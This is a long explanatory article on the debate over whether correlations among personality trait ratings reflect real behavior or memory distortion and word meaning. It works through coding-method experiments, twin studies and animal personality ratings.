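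Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that counts would make a poor personality test, but they wanted them to test whether memory distorts, which requires a record that does not depend on memory. They asked how anyone could detect distortion without simple and direct measures. If the observers had judged each child's character as teachers do, they might have made the same mistakes as the raters, and a match between the two would not show that the ratings were accurate.

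This is a good defense of crude measures. Counting throws away information, but that alone should mostly weaken the correlations without favoring a particular pattern. The defense fails if the recording rule changes which categories seem to go together, and Daniel Romer and William Revelle argued in 1984 that the usual rule does.

### One label per act

Under the usual rule, called one-label coding, an observer assigns each act to the single category that fits it best. Suppose a monkey walks up to a stranger's camera and takes it apart. The act is both bold and curious, but if the observer picks "curious", the monkey's count for boldness doesn't change. Similarly, "You should call your sister" is both advice and a suggestion, but the observer can count it only under "advise" or under "suggest".

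The alternative is full scaling, in which the observer scores each act on every category. Romer and Revelle compared the two methods using eight interpersonal traits arranged in a circle in this order: dominant, arrogant, cold, introverted, submissive, unassuming, warm and extraverted. They imagined eight acts, one for each trait, and worked out what each method would record if the observer made no mistakes.

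With one-label coding, the scores for "dominant" across the eight acts are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the scores for "arrogant" are 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Each has an average of 1/8 and a variance of 1/8 − 1/64 = 7/64. No act has a 1 in both lists, so their covariance is 0 − 1/64. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

$$r = \frac{-1/64}{7/64} = -\frac{1}{7} \approx -0.14$$

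The same calculation applies to every pair of traits, including opposites. With k categories, the correlation is −1/(k − 1), which approaches zero as k increases.

With full scaling, the dominant act gets a 2 for "dominant", a 1 for each neighboring trait, and so on down to −2 for "submissive" on the other side of the circle. The scores for "dominant" across the eight acts become 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, and those for "arrogant" become 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0. Both lists average zero. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up gives 8, while the squares in each list add up to 12, so the correlation is 8/12, or 0.67. Full scaling nearly reproduces the correlations that the circle predicts from meaning:

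| Pair of traits | Expected from meaning | One-label coding | Full scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant, arrogant | 0.71 | −0.14 | 0.67 |
| Dominant, warm | 0.00 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Dominant, unassuming | −0.71 | −0.14 | −0.67 |
| Dominant, submissive | −1.00 | −0.14 | −1.00 |

If researchers code behavior with one label and then collect memory ratings on every trait, the two matrices will differ even if nobody forgets anything. Romer and Revelle add that if each person keeps showing the same kind of behavior, watching people for longer makes the counts more reliable but does not remove the bias.

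However, the example leaves out the main way one-label coding can find a relationship, which is by showing that the same people perform both kinds of act. Suppose Anna gives five orders and starts five conversations in a day, while Ben does neither. If most people resemble Anna or Ben, the counts of orders and conversations will correlate strongly, even though each act received only one label. One-label coding still misses that a single act may fit two descriptions.

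Shweder and D'Andrade could reply that they wanted to leave out acts that count toward two traits at once. If an observer scores one remark as both dominant and arrogant, the resulting correlation comes from the overlap between the two words, just as "punctual" and "reliable" correlate because people judge both from the same late arrivals. It doesn't show that people who behave in one way also behave in another. Romer and Revelle would answer that the remark really is both, and that a record showing only one is wrong. Much of the dispute is about whether a correlation between traits should include such acts.

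One-label coding also forces observers to choose between similar categories for the same act. Two observers who see identical behavior may divide it differently between "advise" and "suggest", and each act added to one count is taken from the other. This lowers the correlation between similar categories, which favors the systematic distortion hypothesis.

Romer and Revelle thought this might explain why "advise" and "suggest" correlated in ratings made from memory but not in the coding in D'Andrade's videotape study. D'Andrade's observers could put an act into several categories, so the objection doesn't apply directly. But Romer and Revelle suspected that the observers seldom did, because otherwise categories with similar meanings should have correlated positively.

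They also pointed out that 23 of the 55 correlations in the coding were below −0.30, compared with 9 in the memory ratings, and treated the difference as statistically significant. But with only four people on the tape, chance alone would produce about 21 correlations that low, so finding 23 is not evidence that the observers avoided using two labels.

### Eight observers, eight fictional people

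To test their argument, Romer and Revelle had eight psychology graduate students read about eight fictional men. They randomly assigned four students to each coding method. Each man had one of the eight traits in the circle, and four sentences described him. The dominant man, for instance, was self-confident, domineering, assertive and firm on different occasions, in sentences such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting."

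The students first learned the men's names. A computer then showed them the 32 sentences one at a time, with sentences about different men intermixed. After each sentence, students in the one-label condition chose the trait that best described the behavior. Those in the full-scaling condition rated the behavior on all eight traits, from 1 to 7. Afterwards, all eight students rated every man from memory on all eight traits, again from 1 to 7.

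This produced two matrices for each student, one from the immediate coding and one from memory. For the semantic matrix, Romer and Revelle used the correlations that the circle predicts. The average matrix correlations were:

| Matrices compared | One-label coding | Full scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate coding and meaning | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Memory ratings and meaning | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Immediate coding and memory ratings | 0.45 | 0.91 |

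The results for one-label coding look like systematic distortion, since meaning predicted the memory ratings better than it predicted the immediate coding. With full scaling, meaning predicted the immediate coding slightly better. Random error in the coding doesn't explain the difference, because students in both conditions coded the four sentences about each man consistently (average reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.91).

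With the immediate coding held constant, the partial correlation between meaning and memory under one-label coding is

$$\frac{0.67 - 0.40 \times 0.45}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.40^2)(1 - 0.45^2)}} \approx 0.60$$

For full scaling, the same formula gives −0.06. A researcher using one-label coding would conclude that the students added a great deal of meaning when they recalled the men, while one using full scaling would conclude that they added none.

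Romer and Revelle explained the second result with a causal model. Meaning affects how observers interpret an act, and that interpretation affects what they remember. If meaning has no further effect on memory, its correlation with the memory ratings should be the product of the correlations for the two steps, 0.71 × 0.91 = 0.65. The actual correlation was 0.63. On this model, the likeness between ratings and meaning was already present when the observers first described what they saw, so it doesn't show that memory distorts anything.

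Eight observers are very few, but the difference between the methods is clear. The correlations between immediate coding and meaning ranged from 0.19 to 0.49 with one-label coding and from 0.65 to 0.76 with full scaling. If the method made no difference, random assignment would put the four lowest values in the one-label group 1 time in 70. The partial correlations for each student don't overlap either. They range from 0.37 to 0.73 with one-label coding and from about −0.3 to 0.3 with full scaling.

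### What full scaling measures

The design of the experiment is a bigger problem than its size. No man showed two kinds of behavior. The dominant man was never described with a word for extraversion, nor the extraverted man with a word for dominance. If "going together" means that the same people do both things, dominance and extraversion did not go together at all, and one-label coding was right. The two could correlate only because their meanings overlap, so the experiment could not show whether full scaling also detects relationships between different acts.

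The students also never saw any behavior. They read that Rick was self-confident, and those in the full-scaling condition then judged how dominant, arrogant or warm that was. This is close to Mulaik's trait-word rating task, where the correlations could come only from the raters' ideas about the words. Romer and Revelle called the descriptions a "helpful shortcut" and expected real behavior to make the coding less reliable without favoring either method. But observers of real behavior would also have had something besides words to judge.

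The partial correlation of about zero therefore fits Romer and Revelle's model, but it also fits the view that raters impose the same pattern whenever someone asks them for ratings. The circle is a general model of the eight words, and each student probably understood them a little differently. A student who thinks of "cold" as especially close to "arrogant" will show this in both the immediate ratings and the ratings from memory, so the immediate ratings measure that student's understanding of the words better than the circle does. Holding the immediate ratings constant would then remove the link between the circle and the ratings from memory, even if the student had relied only on the meanings of the words both times.

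One student's results show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. The student's memory ratings of the men correlated at only 0.11 with the immediate ratings, so the student had largely lost track of who had done what. Yet the correlations between traits had almost the same pattern in both sets of ratings (a matrix correlation of 0.92). The student may have filled in the pattern from the meanings of the words, or may have remembered eight personalities correctly but attached them to the wrong names, which would leave the correlations between traits unchanged.

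Romer and Revelle described a procedure that would reduce the problem. A separate observer would watch for each category, moving a pen up and down on a steadily moving roll of paper to record how strongly the behavior showed it. The observer for "dominant" would not know what the observer for "arrogant" had recorded, so one person's beliefs about how traits go together could not link the two records directly. They considered the procedure perhaps utopian, and in their experiment the same student rated all eight traits. The procedure would also leave the overlap between the words, since both observers would respond to a remark that was dominant and arrogant at once.

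Romer and Revelle do not consider keeping the overlap a defect. They compare raters to scientists who measure the sides of many different rectangles. Length and width are separate concepts, so the scientists expect the two measurements to be unrelated and would suspect their instruments if the measurements were correlated. They argue that, similarly, friendlier people should also be less hostile, because that is part of what the words mean. A questionnaire whose correlations follow the meanings of the words would then be working properly.

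This argument is convincing for near-synonyms and opposites. It is much weaker for words like "talkative" and "adventurous", because one can't tell from their meanings whether talkative people are also adventurous. The rectangles raise the same difficulty. Length and width are separate concepts, but longer envelopes are usually wider too. One has to measure a particular set of objects to find out whether their length and width go together.

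Later studies compared the two methods on real behavior. In *Retrospective estimates of act frequencies* (1987), eight groups of six men discussed controversial topics on videotape. Five judges watched each whole discussion and then estimated how often each man had performed each of 16 kinds of act. Four other judges coded each act as soon as they saw it. Two assigned it to exactly one category, and two rated how typical it was of all 16. The correlations from the typicality ratings matched those from the five judges' estimates substantially better than the correlations from single-category coding did. Romer and Revelle would have predicted this result, but this time the judges had watched people instead of reading adjectives.

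But the advantage depends on how one measures the match. *Untersuchungen zur faktoriellen Struktur retrospektiv geschätzter und on-line kodierter Verhaltensfrequenzen* (1987) covers what appear to be the same discussions but compares factor structures instead of correlations. One-label coding came closest to the later estimates in that comparison. The two results need not contradict each other, because a few factors summarize only the main pattern in a matrix. Still, they make it hard to argue that one-label coding always hides the structure that raters remember.

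The videotapes also don't settle whether observers' beliefs influence the record under full scaling. In *Fact and fiction in implicit personality theory* (1987), which used discussion groups of the same kind, judges estimated how likely a person who does one thing is to do another. Their beliefs closely matched the correlations in both the immediate coding and the later estimates. People may have learned correctly which behaviors go together, or the observers may have used such beliefs when they decided what each act was typical of.

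*Inferring interpersonal traits from behavior* (1993) reported experimental evidence that memory does matter. Participants read about six fictional people, each described by acts that expressed one of six traits. When they rated a person immediately after reading about that person alone, their ratings closely followed how typical the acts were of each trait. When they had to keep several people in mind before rating them, their ratings followed the relations between the trait concepts.

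The second result is what we would expect if forgetting works as Shweder and D'Andrade proposed, and it came from a design much like Romer and Revelle's. Full scaling may explain part of the gap between coded behavior and memory, but this experiment suggests that forgetting also contributes to it.

### Verbs and adjectives

Gün Semin and Lorraine Greenslade asked whether the distortion depends on the kind of words researchers use. They distinguished verbs for concrete acts, such as "laugh" and "criticize", from trait adjectives, such as "lively" and "reserved". Suppose someone in a supermarket puts a pack of caviar in a bag, pockets something else, jokes with the cashier and walks out. An observer can record each act without deciding what sort of person this is. Calling the person dishonest requires an interpretation, which will change if the person turns out to own the shop.

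In Semin and Greenslade's view, adjectives get much of their meaning from their relations to other adjectives. Someone who calls a person honest can hardly call the same person dishonest without explaining the contradiction. Verbs are less restrictive, since a person can agree and disagree, or laugh and cry, in the same conversation. Semin and Greenslade therefore expected similarity in meaning to predict ratings on adjectives but not on verbs. The systematic distortion hypothesis, which attributes the distortion to a general weakness of human judgment, predicts an effect on both.

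They tested this in 1985 with 255 students at the University of Mannheim. Thirty students judged the similarity in meaning of all 120 pairs of 16 terms, ten verbs and six adjectives. Each of the other 225 imagined a typical extravert, a typical introvert or "a person" in one of five settings: a pub, a seminar, an ice hockey match, a demonstration or everyday life in general. There were 15 students for each of the 15 combinations. These students rated how often the person would do what each verb described and how well each adjective applied.

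For every combination, Semin and Greenslade calculated the correlations between the verbs and between the adjectives, then compared them with the semantic matrix:

| Terms | Average matrix correlation with meaning | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten verbs | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.52 |
| Six adjectives | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.94 |

Squaring the average correlations gives a shared variation of about 6% for verbs and 69% for adjectives. The students' answers on the verbs also varied with the setting. They expected an unspecified person to smoke much more in a pub than in a seminar (5.1 against 2.3 on the seven-point scale) and to criticize more at a hockey match than in a pub (6.3 against 3.9). The setting had no reliable overall effect on their answers for the adjectives. Semin and Greenslade concluded that Shweder and D'Andrade had mistaken a property of certain words for a general weakness in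 how people think.

Part of the gap between 0.24 and 0.83 may come from the choice of terms. The six adjectives include "reserved" and "talkative", which are nearly opposites, and such strong contrasts make correlations easier to predict from meaning. The verbs include "smoke", which has little connection in meaning with any of the others. Each correlation also came from only 15 students. In 19 out of 20 samples of that size, the correlation between two unrelated items will fall anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. If the verbs were only weakly related, this much noise could hide a moderate influence of meaning.

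More importantly, the students imagined the people they rated, so the experiment has no behavior matrix and cannot show that the ratings are accurate. It shows only that ratings on verbs can depart from meaning. People can also know that smoking is more common in pubs without knowing whether those who smoke a lot also joke a lot. For evidence about accuracy, Semin and Greenslade cited their own unpublished 1984 study, in which people watched a real episode and rated it from memory using only verbs. The ratings correlated highly with the recorded behavior and hardly at all with meaning. This contradicts D'Andrade's videotape study, which also used only verbs but found that ratings from memory tended to follow meaning.

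Semin's own later work complicates the contrast between concrete and abstract descriptions. In *Explaining perceived cross-situational consistency*, Semin and Krahé (1988) gave 60 students 21 pairs of concrete descriptions, such as how neatly someone keeps a desk and how thoroughly the same person takes class notes. The students judged only how similar the two descriptions in each pair were in meaning. Earlier researchers, including Newcomb, had measured how strongly the behaviors in each pair correlated in real people. The students' average judgments correlated with those measured correlations at 0.86 for conscientious behaviors, 0.68 for friendly ones and 0.61 for extraverted ones.

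Each of these figures is based on seven pairs, chosen in an earlier study to range from unrelated to strongly related, so the figures probably overstate how well meaning predicts behavior in general. But they show that similarity in meaning can matter for concrete descriptions, and that a rater who relies on it will not always be wrong about how people behave.

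## Shared acts and twin studies, 1982 to 2008

In *Toward an Understanding of Trait Interrelations* (1986), the psychologist Peter Borkenau argued that one act can be an instance of several traits, so words with similar meanings refer partly to the same behavior. Similarity in meaning might therefore predict how behaviors actually correlate. If it does, a match between ratings and meaning is not evidence that the ratings are wrong.

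### Acts that count toward two traits

Suppose people do three kinds of things. Striking up a conversation with a stranger is both talkative and sociable, telling a long story is only talkative, and going to a party and mostly listening is only sociable. Suppose also that how often someone does one of these is unrelated to how often they do the others, and that each count has a variance of 1.

A complete record of talkativeness adds up conversations and stories, and a complete record of sociability adds up conversations and parties. Each total has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1 because both include the conversations. The correlation between them is therefore

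$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 2}} = 0.5$$

An observer who must give each act a single label, and always labels the conversations "talkative", will find a correlation of 0 between talkativeness and sociability. A rater with perfect memory will still describe talkative people as more sociable. Someone who judges only the words will call them similar, because many of the same acts are instances of both. The ratings will match the meanings better than they match the coded behavior, as in the studies that Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed, even though the rater's memory is accurate.

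Borkenau and Fritz Ostendorf called this the systematic overlap hypothesis and tested it in 1987 with their videotapes of 48 men in discussion groups. If they were right, ratings from memory should resemble a record in which one act can count toward several categories more closely than a record that gives each act only one label. The correlations in *Retrospective estimates of act frequencies* matched this prediction, but the factor structures in *Untersuchungen zur faktoriellen Struktur retrospektiv geschätzter und on-line kodierter Verhaltensfrequenzen* did not.

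The discussion groups were also an easy test of memory. The judges watched six men and gave their estimates after each discussion, whereas Newcomb's camp observers had many days of behavior to recall. Accurate estimates under these conditions do not show that a teacher or a zookeeper would be equally accurate after a month.

Even if Borkenau was right, his argument supports the raters better than it supports broad personality traits. In the example, the whole correlation of 0.5 comes from the conversations. People who tell long stories don't go to more parties, so we couldn't use the number of stories someone tells to predict how sociable they are. As the words are normally used, Borkenau's raters are right that talkative people are more sociable. Whether people who do one kind of thing also tend to do another remains an open question.

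### How accurate are beliefs about traits?

Borkenau and Ostendorf also asked whether people's implicit personality theories were true. In *Fact and fiction in implicit personality theory*, the judges' beliefs about which acts go together closely matched the correlations in the recorded behavior. The judges who watched the tapes knew roughly how common each kind of act was. But people did not use this knowledge properly when they estimated how likely someone who does one thing is to do another.

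To illustrate this mistake, suppose 40 of the 48 men disagree with someone during the discussion, 12 tell a joke, and 10 do both. Of the men who joke, 10 of 12 (83%) also disagree, but of the men who disagree, 10 of 40 (25%) also joke. The percentages differ because disagreeing is much more common than joking. A judge who neglects this might give similar estimates for both percentages. Yet joking and disagreeing are uncorrelated here, since 83% of all 48 men disagree, the same percentage as among those who joke.

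People can therefore be bad at estimating these probabilities and still know which acts are positively or negatively correlated. Borkenau and Ostendorf concluded that implicit personality theories are accurate in the ways that matter for personality ratings. This weakens Shweder's comparison with magic. Unlike a healer's belief that fowl excrement cures ringworm, a rater's belief that talkative people are sociable may be true of most people.

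It is harder to establish whether such beliefs come from observing people or from knowing the language. Semin and Krahé had explained personality judgments by similarity of meaning. Borkenau objected, giving the link between school grades and intelligence as an example. Krahé and Semin's reply, *In search of explanations*, argued that similarity of meaning was still a simpler and better explanation than the idea that people reason about traits somewhat as test designers do. Simplicity is a weak argument here, because most people expect intelligent students to get good grades even though getting them does not seem to be part of what "intelligent" means. Some beliefs about traits therefore probably come from experience with people.

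### The effect of forgetting

According to the systematic distortion hypothesis, raters who can't remember what someone did rely on the meanings of words, and the resulting pattern in their ratings is mostly false. Borkenau's work weakened the second claim much more than the first.

The 1993 experiment in *Inferring interpersonal traits from behavior* supports the first, because participants who had to keep several people in mind inferred one trait from another instead of from the acts.

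A rater who infers one trait from another will be right about anyone who fits the usual pattern, but will wrongly assume that a talkative person who avoids company is sociable. If raters do this often, they will miss the exceptions and exaggerate the correlation, even though they are right that it is positive. This may partly explain why Newcomb's observers reported such high correlations between behaviors that were only weakly related in the daily records.

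If raters infer more when they know less, the structure of their ratings should change with the amount of information they have. Borkenau and Liebler (1994), in *The Factor Structure of Trait Ratings Depends on the Extent of Information*, reported such a change. They videotaped people, varied how much of the material strangers received, and collected ratings from close acquaintances and the people themselves. The result qualifies Passini and Norman's finding that students who had never spoken to each other produced nearly the same five factors as well-acquainted people. If the structure changes with what raters have seen, fixed ideas about words cannot explain all of it.

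Later researchers often treated the question as settled. For example, *Assessing Chimpanzee Personality and Subjective Well-Being in Japan* (Weiss, Inoue-Murayama and colleagues, 2009) cites Borkenau's 1992 review for the conclusion that the five-factor model is not an artifact of raters' implicit personality theories. The discussion groups support the narrower conclusion that such theories can be largely accurate, and raters may still use them to fill in what they don't know.

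### Correlating one twin with the other

In all these studies, the same person rated both traits. Twin studies can avoid this. Breland (1972) had already used twins to divide the correlations between scores on a scholarship exam into hereditary and environmental parts, working partly from correlations between one twin's score on one scale and the other twin's score on another. David Rowe applied the same idea to the dispute about personality ratings in *Monozygotic Twin Cross-Correlations as a Validation of Personality Structure* (1982).

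Suppose Clara and Dora are identical twins and each rates herself. We pair Clara's "talkative" with Dora's "sociable" instead of Clara's own, do the same for many other pairs of twins, and correlate the ratings. Say the two ratings correlate at 0.60 within individuals, and identical twins correlate at 0.50 on any real characteristic.

If a single inherited disposition makes people both talkative and sociable, and accounts for the whole 0.60, the correlation across twins should be 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. But the two traits may be unrelated, and Clara may have rated herself high on both because she felt pleased with herself that day. Her mood gives us no reason to expect a high rating from Dora, so in that case the correlation across twins should be 0.

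Rowe found that traits correlated in much the same pattern across twins as within individuals. The correlations across twins were smaller because even identical twins differ. This is strong evidence that the pattern does not come only from something peculiar to one person's answers, such as a mood or a private opinion of oneself.

It is much weaker evidence against the systematic distortion hypothesis. The hypothesis doesn't require raters to be wrong about every trait. Clara may know perfectly well how much she talks and then infer from this how sociable she is. If Dora does the same, and the twins really are similar in talkativeness, Clara's "talkative" will correlate with Dora's "sociable" even if talking and seeking company are completely unrelated. Under the same assumptions as before, four explanations lead to these results:

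| Source of the correlation | Within individuals | Across twins |
|---|---|---|
| One inherited disposition affects both traits | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A mood affects both of a person's answers | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| People infer how sociable they are from how much they talk | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Both words refer partly to the same acts | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In the third row, 60% of a one-unit difference in talkativeness carries over into rated sociability. The twins correlate at 0.50 in talkativeness, so the correlation across twins is again 0.60 × 0.50. In the last row, both twins' ratings are based on acts like striking up conversations. If twins are similar in how often they do this, the overlap between the words is enough to produce the correlation. Using two raters doesn't remove this overlap or the inference from talkativeness to sociability.

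Weiss (2017), in *A human model for primate personality*, takes the twin studies to show that the broad dimensions of human personality come from shared genetic influences rather than from similar meanings or folk theories about traits. (He adds that primate researchers have no comparable twin data.) But if a tendency to strike up conversations is partly inherited, and two questionnaire scales both count it, a genetic analysis will find that the scales share genetic influences. Those influences are real, but the scales may share them because both measure the same tendency.

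### What twins have in common besides traits

Twins might also share beliefs about which traits go together. Stolier, Hehman and Freeman (2020), in *Trait knowledge forms a common structure across social cognition*, argue that people learn such beliefs and use them when they judge faces, people they know about and social groups. Twins who grew up together may well have learned the same beliefs.

However, a shared belief alone would not produce a correlation across twins. If everyone in the sample believes that talkative people are sociable, that belief cannot explain why some pairs rate themselves higher than others. It has to combine with something that varies between pairs, which could be real talkativeness, as in the third row of the table, or a family habit of describing oneself favorably or agreeing with questionnaire items regardless of their content.

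Twins who grew up apart provide a partial check on habits learned at home. *Personality similarity in twins reared apart and together* (1988) covers 44 pairs of identical twins who grew up apart, 217 pairs who grew up together, and 141 pairs of fraternal twins. They completed a questionnaire with 11 narrow scales and three broad ones, and no model that left out genes could account for their resemblance on any of the 14. A shared upbringing is therefore unlikely to be the only reason twins give similar answers. But this result concerns resemblance on each scale, not correlations between different traits, and a tendency to describe oneself favorably might also be partly inherited.

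A stronger test would use questionnaire items that refer to different acts, and would measure one of the two traits from coded behavior. If Clara's account of how much she talks predicted how often an observer saw Dora seek company without talking, neither overlap in the acts measured nor Clara's inferences could easily explain the result.

### Separating the rater from the person

Standard twin studies also mistakenly count the biases of the person who filled in the questionnaire as effects of each twin's own experiences, because both can make identical twins' scores differ. Robert McCrae and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Sources of Structure* (2001), which combined Canadian and German twin data with correlations between different observers of the same person.

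The reasoning is easiest to follow with invented numbers for two traits:

| Who rates the two traits | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Clara rates herself on both | 0.40 |
| Clara rates herself on one, and a friend rates Clara on the other | 0.25 |
| Clara rates herself on one, and Dora rates herself on the other | 0.15 |

The 0.15 across twins reflects genes and family background. Clara and her friend are both describing Clara, so their correlation also includes the effects of experiences that only Clara had, which add 0.10. The remaining 0.15 appears only when one person rates both traits, so McCrae and colleagues would attribute it to bias such as implicit personality theory. This may overestimate the bias, because a friend who sees Clara only at work will miss some things that Clara correctly reports about herself.

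They found the five-factor structure in the part of the correlations due to genes and family. When they divided the remainder, they found it again in the part due to rater bias, but not in the part due to individual experience. The first result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the five factors are only a product of raters' beliefs, but the second shows that those beliefs add to the pattern. One would expect both results if people had learned accurately which traits go together and then relied on that knowledge too much. Items that overlap in meaning could also contribute to the structure in both parts.

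In *Substance and Artifact in the Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five* (2008), McCrae and other colleagues examined the correlations between the five factors. The factors were supposed to be independent, but agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability tend to correlate with each other, as do extraversion and openness. Some psychologists explain these correlations by two broader traits, often called Stability and Plasticity. Others attribute them to raters who describe people too favorably or unfavorably.

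McCrae and colleagues used data from twins and multiple observers to compare statistical models of both explanations. Models with only rater bias fitted better than models with only broader traits, and models with both fitted slightly better still. Model fit does not measure how much of each correlation is bias. In the pooled analysis that Leising and colleagues cite, about three quarters of the average correlation between different traits depended on having the same rater, which gives a rough idea of the size of the bias.

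The question is still in dispute. In *Are the metatraits fact or artifact?*, DeYoung, Tai and colleagues (2026) analyzed pooled data from earlier studies along with American and Croatian samples, and found that the Big Five remained correlated after they controlled for rater bias. They also controlled for items that reflect two factors at once, a form of overlap that Rowe's comparison left in place. But this evidence concerns correlations between factors. Overlap in meaning is likely to be much greater within a single factor, because researchers deliberately group similar items such as "talkative" and "sociable".

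## Animal ratings checked against strangers' ratings and coded behavior, 2003 to 2023

A man whose friends call him sociable may start to act that way, and he will probably use the same word when a psychologist asks him to describe himself. Studying animals avoids this problem. A monkey cannot describe itself, and Uher and Visalberghi (2016) point out in *Observations versus assessments of personality* that it does not adapt its behavior to human beliefs and values. Researchers can also film a captive animal for many hours in situations they choose, then compare its recorded behavior with ratings from its keepers.

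A common defense of trait ratings is that words like "talkative" and "sociable" became similar in meaning because people noticed that the behaviors go together. This defense is weaker for ratings of animals, because the people who shaped the language were mostly watching other people. In *Personality assessment in the Great Apes*, Uher and Asendorpf (2008) see no comparable reason for humans to have developed a systematic vocabulary for the personalities of species they rarely deal with. If keepers' ratings of monkeys followed the meanings of English words, defenders could not easily reply that the words already summarize how monkeys behave.

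### Dogs, owners and acquaintances

Samuel Gosling, Virginia Kwan and Oliver John tested ratings of dogs in *A Dog's Got Personality* (2003). According to the University of Texas at Austin, where Gosling taught, they recruited 78 dogs and their owners at a dog park. The owners rated their dogs and themselves, and an acquaintance who knew both the owner and the dog rated both. The dog ratings covered energy, affection, emotional reactivity and intelligence.

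Gosling and his colleagues used how people rated the dogs' owners as a standard of comparison, because it is hard to say whether people agree well about dogs without knowing how well they agree about each other. Owners and acquaintances rated the dogs consistently, and the researchers concluded that people judge dogs as accurately as they judge other people.

Owners and acquaintances might agree because they talk to each other. Someone who has heard an owner complain about a nervous dog will probably rate it as nervous too. The researchers therefore also observed the dogs in a field test and found that the owners' ratings generally predicted how the dogs behaved.

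They also showed photographs of the dogs to a separate group of judges, who could go only by breed and appearance. Their ratings make it possible to estimate how much of the agreement between owners and acquaintances comes from a shared stereotype about looks. Suppose owners and acquaintances correlate at 0.60 on energy, and each group correlates with the photo judges at 0.40 (invented values). The partial correlation, holding the photo ratings constant, is

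$$\frac{0.60 - 0.40 \times 0.40}{1 - 0.40^2} \approx 0.52$$

Looks would then explain little of the agreement. If each group correlated with the photo judges at 0.75 instead, the partial correlation would fall to 0.09, and looks could explain nearly all of the agreement. But controlling for looks can also remove agreement that is based on behavior. Breeders select dogs for behavior as well as appearance, so a dog that looks energetic may really be energetic.

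The field test is good evidence that owners know something about their dogs, but not that they are right about which traits go together.

### What people project onto dogs

An owner might also describe a dog by describing herself. Kwan, Gosling and John (2008), in *Anthropomorphism as a special case of social perception*, studied this with the social relations model, which separates what the rater contributes to a rating from what the rated individual contributes. Suppose Peter and Paula rate how energetic two dogs are (the numbers are invented):

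| | Rex | Bella | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Paula | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

Peter's ratings average 1 point above the overall average of 4, and Paula's average 1 point below it. These differences are the rater effects. The dog effects are larger, with Rex's ratings averaging 1.5 points above the overall average and Bella's 1.5 points below. Peter's predicted rating of Rex is therefore 4 + 1 + 1.5 = 6.5. He gives Rex a 6, and the half-point difference is either specific to his view of Rex or noise. If people who consider themselves energetic also tend to give dogs high ratings for energy, they may be projecting.

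Kwan and colleagues found that people projected their views of themselves and others no more strongly onto dogs than onto other humans. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Beastly Selves*, Kwan goes further, writing that projection seems to be a greater problem in judgments of humans. The finding is a good answer to the charge that ratings of animals are especially anthropomorphic. But it only shows that projection affects ratings of dogs no more than ratings of people, which are themselves in dispute.

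Projection can also create correlations between traits. If energetic owners tend to be affectionate, and each owner sees her dog as similar to herself, the ratings of the dogs will show the same correlation even if energy and affection are unrelated in dogs. Removing projection would not remove the owners' implicit personality theories, because an owner who considers herself lazy and cold may still believe that energetic dogs are affectionate.

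### Chimpanzees judged from photographs

Passini and Norman had students rate people they had never spoken to. Kramer and Ward (2012), in *Cues to Personality and Health in the Facial Appearance of Chimpanzees*, similarly had 36 students rate 12 chimpanzees from a Welsh zoo on six traits after seeing only two photographs of each face. Six keepers who knew the animals well rated them on the same traits and others in a long questionnaire.

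Kramer and Ward report reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.98 for the pooled judgments of the 36 students. Pooled judgments from that many people can be highly reliable even when individuals agree only modestly, so the table below gives the approximate correlation between two individual students, calculated from these values. The last column shows the average correlation between one student's ratings and the keepers' average ratings.

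| Trait | Student with student | Student with keepers |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Sociable | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Active | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Dominant | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Fearful | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Sympathetic | 0.6 | 0.07 |

The students largely agreed on which chimpanzees looked sympathetic, but their ratings barely correlated with the keepers' (0.07). The students evidently shared a belief about what a sympathetic face looks like, but it was almost useless for judging these chimpanzees. The keepers did not agree very well with one another about this trait, but correcting for that would raise the correlation only to about 0.09.

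Kramer and Ward conclude that people can read several traits from a chimpanzee's face, because the average correlation between the students' and keepers' ratings was significantly above zero for all six traits. But their test treats the students as independent, so it shows only that other students would probably do as well with the same photographs of these 12 chimpanzees. If the students share a stereotype that happens to fit these animals, they will all be right. An earlier study suggests this can happen, because people judged the sociability of a different group of chimpanzees significantly worse than chance.

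The small number of animals is a bigger problem than the number of judges. Pooling the students' ratings would raise the correlation with the keepers for "sociable" to about 0.4, but with 12 animals, two unrelated measures will correlate between −0.58 and 0.58 in 19 out of 20 samples. Only the correlation for health, which pooling would raise to about 0.8, is clearly outside that range.

In *Facial Expression of TIPI Personality and CHMP-Tri Psychopathy Traits in Chimpanzees* (Murray, Goddard and Gordon, 2023), one rater rated 21 unfamiliar chimpanzees at Chester Zoo from photographs, observed them for about 35 hours over the next two months, and then rated them again. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.60 for conscientiousness, 0.56 for openness and 0.51 for extraversion, but only 0.33 for agreeableness and 0.06 for emotional stability.

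Murray and colleagues take the three higher correlations as evidence that chimpanzees' faces convey these traits. But the rater may have remembered the first ratings or held on to first impressions. The animals also ranged in age from 7 months to 53 years. People can easily tell an infant from an old chimpanzee in a photograph, and may expect the infant to be less self-disciplined from its age alone.

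A second expert rated the chimpanzees at the end of the study and agreed well with the first rater (0.82 for conscientiousness and 0.84 for extraversion), so the final ratings were not just one person's first impressions. Correlating the second expert's ratings with the first rater's photo ratings would have been a better test, because the first rater's memory could not have explained a correlation between them.

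When strangers' ratings match those of familiar raters, the face may reveal something about the animal, or the keepers may share the strangers' stereotypes, since they see the same face every day. A mismatch is easier to interpret if the familiar raters agree with each other. The two experts in Chester agreed at 0.63 on emotional stability, although the photo ratings barely predicted the first expert's final ratings. The experts had probably learned something about the animals' behavior that the photographs did not show.

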